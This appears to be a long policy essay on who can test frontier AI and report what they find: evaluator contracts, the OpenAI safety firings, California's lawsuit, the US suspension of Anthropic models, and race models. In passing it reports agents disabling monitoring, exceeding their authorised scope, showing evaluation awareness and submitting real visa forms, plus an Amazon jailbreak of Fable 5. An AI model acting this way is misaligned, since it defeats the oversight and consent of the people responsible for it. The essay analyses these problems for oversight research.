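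Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The reforms made auditors report more truthfully, and far fewer factories passed when they should have failed. Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The reforms were mostly introduced together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor. Repeat measurements probably helped a lot. A second technician can accurately remeasure the smoke from the same chimney, but this kind of check is harder for AI because there is no agreed instrument for measuring misalignment.

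Adding more assessors doesn't solve the problem if the assessed company still chooses among them. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened when Fitch became a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two agencies that had long dominated credit rating. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and less accurate at predicting defaults. One likely reason is that companies pay to have their own bonds rated, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. This was not a randomised experiment, so other changes in the bond market may have contributed.

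A holder that can choose its testers can do something similar. If five lenient testers each have a 5% chance of reporting a problem, there is a 23% chance that at least one will report it. With two tougher testers who each have a 30% chance, that rises to 51%. A holder that chose the five could truthfully say it had admitted more testers.

AI evaluators differ somewhat from rating agencies, since many are non-profits. CNBC (2026) reports that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator also has to consider whether it will lose future work over an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, fears that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue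 could start "rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has a stake in this argument, since it helped draft the part of a bill that would license evaluators.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly to have staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, test Anthropic's safeguards from inside the company. This adds to the problem of developers paying their own evaluators, which Anthropic has acknowledged. Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

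### The terms of an assessment

Contract terms can shape a report even when the testers are good. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four groups assess its work from inside the company. One, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. According to Apollo's account of the terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

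The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Dye's model explains why the right to report a refusal is valuable. Readers will know that OpenAI has withheld something, so it can't rely on them thinking there may have been nothing to withhold. They still won't know whether the missing evidence was a trade secret or bad news. The terms also don't help if only employees know about a problem and none of them tells Apollo.

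The other agreements leave OpenAI with different kinds of influence. METR will set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run, OpenAI's largest of its type so far. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will publish what it learns but report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests Goodfire puts some value on staying separate. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz considers the four groups credible but their access too narrow to meet that promise.

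### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

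The researchers say that OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. In their open letter, the three researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

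Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access. The letter adds that she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. It also says that the researchers' contacts with outsiders took place in discussion with board members and senior executives.

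OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company describes a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter discussed. It says that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published the evidence, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

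Outsiders can't tell from public information which of these accounts is true. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, says most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of the company's history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier employee, has said OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Two years before the latest dismissals, Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. These earlier complaints come from former employees and don't prove the latest one. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI might have good reasons it can't easily share.

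The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If staff don't know which conversations are allowed, cautious people will avoid all of them. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, which can't safely invite evaluators in if its staff hand out secrets.

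The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it didn't pull back, at least formally. It is harder to observe how freely OpenAI's remaining staff will talk to METR's team.

### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public, broke consumer-protection law and created a public nuisance. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations.

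Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the complaint, as CyberScoop reported, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent.

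OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He pointed to its technical report, the independent report it published and its notices to affected organisations, and said the suit singled out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified.

If the state's description is right, OpenAI disclosed a total but withheld what outsiders would need to judge how serious the incidents were. A company that expects a lawsuit also has ordinary legal reasons to say little, so a limited response to a subpoena doesn't prove that it is hiding something worse.

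The suit may also make developers more careful about what they publish, because the state is using OpenAI's disclosures as evidence against it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. But the suit also seeks to hold OpenAI liable for allegedly misleading the public, which should make concealment less attractive. The overall effect will depend largely on whether courts treat disclosed problems more leniently than hidden ones.

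### Bad news that developers have published or acted on

Developers don't always hide alarming results. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. It had planned to release the model in October and was in a close race with Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI's incentives make the decision less surprising. An agent that exceeds its instructions could delete a customer's files or send unrequested messages, so customers would probably have discovered the flaw quickly and blamed OpenAI. The company was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November. A firm can also shelve a product without publishing the full test results or stopping its internal use of the model.

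Publishing a finding is better evidence of openness when customers could not have discovered it themselves. For example, OpenAI reported signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported them in Mythos Preview. Each company could have left these results out, and few outsiders would have known. But as far as the public record shows, neither finding delayed a release, so publishing them may have done the companies little harm.

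OpenAI's report that its agents could disable monitoring was more damaging, as the California suit soon showed. The company still published it, but a state investigation was under way and OpenAI had reason to think the facts might come out. So even this case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without outside pressure.

A fair test of the theory would need an alarming result that would hurt the developer to disclose and was unlikely to become public otherwise. When developers successfully conceal a result, there is no public case to study, so published cases show that developers sometimes report bad news, but not how often.

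### Whether competition strengthens the motive to hide

Competition affects both a firm's incentive to hide alarming results and its chance of being caught. A firm with close rivals has more to gain from hiding a problem, because customers may switch to a competitor during a delay. It also has more to lose if the problem comes out, because customers can leave then too. Exposure is more likely as well, since rivals may test its products and publish results that make its silence suspicious. A dominant firm is less likely to lose customers during a delay, but it also has less to lose if they learn that it hid something, because they have no other supplier to turn to.

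The table uses invented numbers, with each tester again having an independent 20% chance of finding the problem.

| Situation | Gain from hiding | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals, one outside tester | 50 | 100 | 20% | 20 | Yes |
| Close rivals, four outside testers | 50 | 100 | 59% | 59 | No |
| One dominant firm, one outside tester | 20 | 60 | 20% | 12 | Yes |
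| One dominant firm, four outside testers | 20 | 60 | 59% | 35 | No |

With four testers, the dominant firm has the stronger reason to be honest, since its expected loss from hiding the problem exceeds its gain by 15, compared with 9 for the firm with rivals. Race pressure can also lead firms to spend less on safety, which is another point in favour of a dominant firm. But the dominant firm in the example would do better still by admitting only one tester and hiding the problem. And if it were so indispensable that it would lose only 30 from exposure, it would expect to gain from hiding the problem even with four testers.

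Firms can compete over openness as well as speed, as Altman did when he promised to match Anthropic's offer to evaluators. Outsiders can check such public positions against what the firms do. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite calls by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slower pace. A dominant firm could make the same promises, but it would not lose customers to a more open competitor if it broke them.

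In the credit-rating study, the competition was among the assessors, and an agency that gave a harsh rating risked losing the client to another agency. This is not evidence against competition among AI developers, which has the opposite effect because an evaluator that upsets one developer can still work with the others. A firm that alone controlled frontier AI could replace any evaluator with a more agreeable one.

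## When the holder is a state

Like a firm, a state that controlled frontier AI could pick agreeable evaluators, but it would also have powers that no firm has. It could make disclosure a crime, allow only people it had vetted to test the model, and decide which foreigners may use it. An employee who breaks a firm's confidentiality agreement risks dismissal and a lawsuit, while someone who leaks national defence information in the United States risks up to ten years in prison for each offence.

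The threat of prison could silence almost everyone. In the earlier example, 30 employees knew about a problem, and fear of dismissal cut the chance that any of them would tell an outside evaluator to 26%. If the threat of prison made each employee only a fifth as likely to speak as fear of dismissal did, that chance would fall to about 6%.

### How classification would work

If the US government ran its own frontier project, it would probably use its existing system for military secrets. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009) set out the main rules.

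Officials would first decide who may know that the model exists. People normally need a security clearance and a job that requires the information. For the most sensitive work, officials limit access to a list of named people and can hide the whole programme from everyone else. Outside evaluators who don't know that a model exists can't ask for access to it or challenge a refusal.

Anyone who tested the model would need the same clearance, a place on the list, and approved premises and computers. The state grants clearances and can withdraw them, so in effect it would license its own testers. With rare exceptions, only American citizens qualify, which would exclude many of the AI researchers who work in the United States. Even if vetting didn't favor lenient people, the smaller pool of testers would probably have more similar backgrounds and might share more blind spots.

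A tester who found something alarming could not simply publish it. A report that draws on classified information is also classified, and people with access to the most sensitive material must submit their later writing for review.

The finding would instead go to the programme's managers, who could fix the problem, order more tests or accept the risk. A tester who disagreed could go to a superior, an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Staff on a similar project might never hear about the flaw, because they weren't on the first project's list. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but only someone who has seen the finding can tell whether they have done so. Automatic declassification generally comes after 25 years, too late for a warning about a particular model to be useful.

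A milder version of this system already applies to privately owned models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump's order of 2 June, calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, and the government can help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form, but as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

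There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. A developer can still publish its own results, because the 2009 order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced for it, but in a state-run project the order would cover all the results.

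### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government blocked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models that it neither owned nor had classified. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed their findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

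On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rasser writes that it is unsettled whether these rules cover a model that foreigners use on American servers, because the software never leaves the country. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June. According to SC Media UK, its developers in Canada had lost access to the models.

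Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about the Amazon technique, which had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Rasser says it is unclear whether any third party checked Amazon's claims. He also notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models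 would be used. An observer could suspect retaliation, but Rasser's case for a proper review process doesn't depend on it.

Anthropic's defence relied on comparisons with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. A lone holder accused of releasing a uniquely dangerous model could have compared it only with its own older models.

Before the launch, UK AISI, several private groups, the US government and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The directive barred foreign testers, and the shutdown also cut off Americans who tested the model as customers. CAISI, the government's own tester, could continue, and it tested both the original safeguards and the new ones Anthropic developed during the suspension. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. But most of the people who might have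 checked CAISI's work could not examine the model while the government's decision was in dispute.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and computing power for their tests. These promises strengthen the government's own testing but do little for testers outside government.

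OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also went through a government process before its limited preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this process should not become the long-term default.

In the suspension, the state controlled access without taking ownership. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Lutnick's directive fits neither category. Anthropic kept the weights. It also publicly disputed the decision on the day it received the letter, which staff in a classified state project could not have done.

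Foreign testers again had trouble getting access in September, when UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did receive it. Nobody has shown that the US government was responsible. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November, so it had not lost access to all American models.

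### What CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force can do

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It can test models that companies submit and open-weight models that anyone can download, but the June order gives it no power to make a company submit a model or to block a release. CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA also wrote ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

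The centre has also stopped publishing its research. An Associated Press story in N+, *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, says Congress began in August to ask why. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear that the government could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

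The centre's leadership has also been unstable. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily. None of this proves that anyone has altered a test result, but outsiders can't check results that are withheld from them.

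Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of senior officials, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the committee, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027 to make recommendations. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, but it did commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

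The Force can coordinate agencies and pressure companies. It has no known testing staff, and its charter calls for recommendations under existing legal powers, as Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports. But its members have their own powers. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies.

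The Force's first case shows how much it depends on developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself, and without that report officials might not have known which company to contact. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk (2026).

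The Force has since told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and Clayton says it is considering making this compulsory. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will design the reporting system. Rasser recalls that Michael publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which might make Anthropic less eager to report its failures to him. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, but the new system will provide one only if federal officials publish the reports they receive.

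### Two warnings about nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both regulate and promote the nuclear industry. In 1957 the AEC published *WASH-740*, a study of the damage a reactor accident could do, which estimated 3,400 deaths in the worst case.

In 1964 the AEC asked the same laboratory, Brookhaven, to update the study. Companies were planning much larger reactors, and Congress was about to reconsider the law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. The new worst case was far higher, up to 45,000 deaths in some working papers. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the congressional committee on atomic energy that the damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 estimate. He gave no figures, and the AEC never completed a report. It released the working papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

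The AEC had an argument for not publishing the figures, because the calculations assumed that safety systems had failed and gave little indication of how likely that was. But it could have published them with that caveat, as it had in 1957. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave regulation and promotion to separate agencies.

Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force a similar double role, telling it to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The parallel is only partial because the force isn't a regulator. The Justice Department's new AI task force is a closer parallel. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that this task force organises law enforcement on AI and also advises on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

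In the Soviet case, the flaws had already appeared in working reactors. The main source is *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant damaged fuel in a reactor of the type later used at Chernobyl and revealed weaknesses in the design. In 1983 tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase the reaction in part of the core. Soviet authorities knew about both events, but the lessons did not reach the operators at Chernobyl. In April 1986 they pressed the emergency shutdown button with most of the rods withdrawn, and the power surged.

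Secrecy probably wasn't the only cause. *INSAG-7* describes poor communication between designers and plants, and a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Secrecy made these failures harder to correct, because scientists outside the system couldn't point them out.

It also misled the outside investigators. In 1986 the same advisory group relied largely on what Soviet officials told it and blamed mainly the operators. Its revised account, published six years later, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. An outside assessor of a state's AI model could make the same mistake if it had to rely on the state's records.

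The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Radiation crosses borders, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it before Moscow announced the accident. A model that misled its users inside a secret programme might leave no trace abroad. Reactor physics was also public enough for outside scientists to make their own rough estimates, whereas testers need the model itself to find most of its flaws. Warnings about reactors also stayed relevant for longer. The AEC's working papers still described the dangers of large reactors eight years later, but an eight-year-old warning about a language model would be of little use today because it would date from late 2018, before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

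Openness is more valuable for AI than for reactors because copies of a model are identical, so they all share any flaw, and the holder can replace every copy much faster than it could rebuild a fleet of reactors.

### How war or an arms race strengthens the case for secrecy

In a conflict, a government has more reason to hide an alarming result, because an enemy could exploit the flaw it reveals. It also has more reason to restrict testing to people it trusts, and less to fear if the public finds out, since many people accept secrecy in wartime. Clayton has already said that the "risk of not being first is high".

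Fear of falling behind can also make safety tests seem pointless. Suppose officials think there is a 4% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause a loss of 100, and a bad test result would raise that chance to 20%. In peacetime, delaying the model causes a loss of 5. Without a test they deploy it, because the expected loss from the flaw is only 4. A bad result raises the expected loss to 20, so the test is useful because it leads them to wait. In an arms race, a delay might cause a loss of 30, so they would deploy the model even after a bad result. They then have no reason to run the test, since a bad result would only create a record of a warning they had ignored.

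US policy shows some of these pressures. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memorandum also provides for a classified annex and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. A supplier that objected to how an agency used its model could therefore lose its contract.

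But a government that depends on AI in war also has a strong reason to make sure it works. A model that did not follow orders could endanger the government's own forces. The memorandum calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, according to Executive Gov. An arms race could therefore increase testing inside the state while reducing what outsiders learn from it.

### Who can check a state from within

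Unlike most firms, states also have institutions that can challenge the people in charge. The table describes what each institution could do about a secret state-run model, based mainly on the American system.

| Institution | Can it test the model itself? | Other powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | No, but it can fund a body that does | Question officials, demand documents, cut funding | Few members may know about the most secret programmes |
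| Inspector general | Not usually; it investigates people and records | Interview staff, receive complaints, report to the legislature | The president can dismiss the inspector |
| Courts | No | Order disclosure, hear experts, stop unlawful acts | Someone must sue first |
| Cleared scientists | Yes, if the programme admits them | Repeat tests and challenge conclusions | They can't publish |
| Allied institute | Yes, if the state shares the model | Use its own methods and advise its own government | The state can cut off access |

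Legislators can ask good questions and still not get useful answers. Congress started asking about CAISI's missing reports in August, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing. In 1965, Seaborg wrote to a congressional committee that the accident estimate had got worse, but he did not say by how much. A committee with its own technical staff might have insisted on the figures.

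Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine, so they can reach people and documents that a legislature might not know about. The defence secretary can halt an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but the inspector must then inform Congress. This is similar to Apollo's right to report that OpenAI has refused to confirm something, because Congress at least learns of the inquiry. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

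Judges often accept the government's claim that evidence is too secret to use in court. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the families of three civilians who died in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing the report would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without showing it even to a judge. When relatives read the report decades later, it described mechanical problems and errors and had little about the secret equipment on board.

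Scientists with clearances can examine the model directly, which the other domestic institutions can't do. They may also have better access than any outsider would get from a private firm. But Brookhaven's scientists had full access to their own accident calculations, and the AEC still kept the results from the public for eight years. Cleared scientists can correct a programme if its managers want to know the truth. Otherwise, the scientists need a legislator or inspector willing to act on a finding the public can't see.

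Allied institutes have the advantage of answering to a different government. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). US officials couldn't have dismissed its staff over an unwelcome result, but they could have stopped it from testing the next model, as the June directive did for foreigners everywhere. An ally can test only for as long as the holder allows, unless it has a right to the model, as a partner in a joint project might.

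## The argument that one developer could be tested better than several rivals

When several firms compete, outsiders have more models to test and more firms to ask for access, but every firm also has a reason to hurry. A single developer, whether a firm, a state or a group of states, might allow more thorough testing than any of today's competitors do.

Outside evaluators would have more time to test a single developer's models. They now sometimes get a week or less, but a developer that nobody could overtake would lose little by giving them three months. They could then design new tests, repeat the ones that went wrong and check whether fixes had worked.

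Good evaluators are scarce, and with only one frontier model they could all study it. Suppose twelve teams each have an independent 10% chance of finding a given flaw. If they divide evenly among four developers, three teams test each model and together have a 27% chance of finding that flaw in it. If all twelve test the same model, the chance is 72%.

Four developers also have four sets of weights to protect. If each has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 19%, compared with 5% for a single developer with equally good security. Careful testing of one model also does little good if another developer releases an equally dangerous one without testing it.

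### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the worry about haste as a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

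A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team takes complete precautions. With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A lone team takes complete precautions because it has no rival to beat.

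Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for a fierce race in which taking risks helps a lot (µ = 1, e = 1) and a milder one in which capability matters more (µ = 5, e = 0.5).

| What each team knows | Fierce race, two teams | Fierce race, five teams | Milder race, two teams | Milder race, five teams |
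|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception in the table occurs because the weak teams take the risks when each team knows only its own capability, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In the model, knowledge of capabilities never makes the race safer than complete ignorance does. This is a possible argument against publishing test scores, since developers learn from them how close their rivals are. But the teams in the model learn only about capabilities. It leaves out the possibility that someone discovers a flaw in the AI and warns the others.

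The case for a lone developer also depends heavily on assuming that a team knows how safe its AI is and can make it completely safe by accepting enough delay. A real developer might take every precaution it can think of and still miss a flaw. Extra time would then help only if someone used it to find the flaw, and the model includes no outside testers who could do so. The model also assumes that everything depends on who finishes first, but the lead among today's firms has changed hands within a month.

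### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers can be more dangerous than one even if none of them is in a hurry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group of people who all want the common good and could each take some step alone. If each relies on their own judgement, the step is taken whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it is worthwhile.

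Suppose that releasing a model would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each developer estimates that value with an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would release the model 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases it is 29% with two developers, 50% with four and 58% with five.

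The same arithmetic applies to independent testers, since each additional tester makes it more likely that somebody finds a flaw. Bostrom and colleagues note that information is also more likely to come out when more journalists have it. They give this as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because publication can do harm. But the public often ought to know about an alarming test result, and in those cases the same effect is a reason to have several testers.

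Having a single developer is one remedy among several. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, or act only if the expected benefit is well above zero. A regulator with the power to block any release could also prevent the mistake while leaving several developers in business.

The curse may also be less of a problem in practice than in theory. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice against acting alone. One of their examples also suggests that restricting knowledge to a few holders has limits. Only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, when staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it.

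### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides some of the clearest evidence of race pressure. The company used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

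Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

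The change was smaller than it looks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps that sentence and the condition about a significant lead.

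Anthropic (2026) cites three reasons for the new policy besides competition: an unfavourable political climate, tests that couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and security standards that no company could meet alone. A firm without rivals could face all three. So the policy shows that fear of rivals affects what a developer will promise, but not that Anthropic has released a model it would otherwise have held back.

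Williams and Freund explain that the old promise also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A lone developer under a similar promise would have the same incentive, and outsiders would have no comparable model to check its judgment against.

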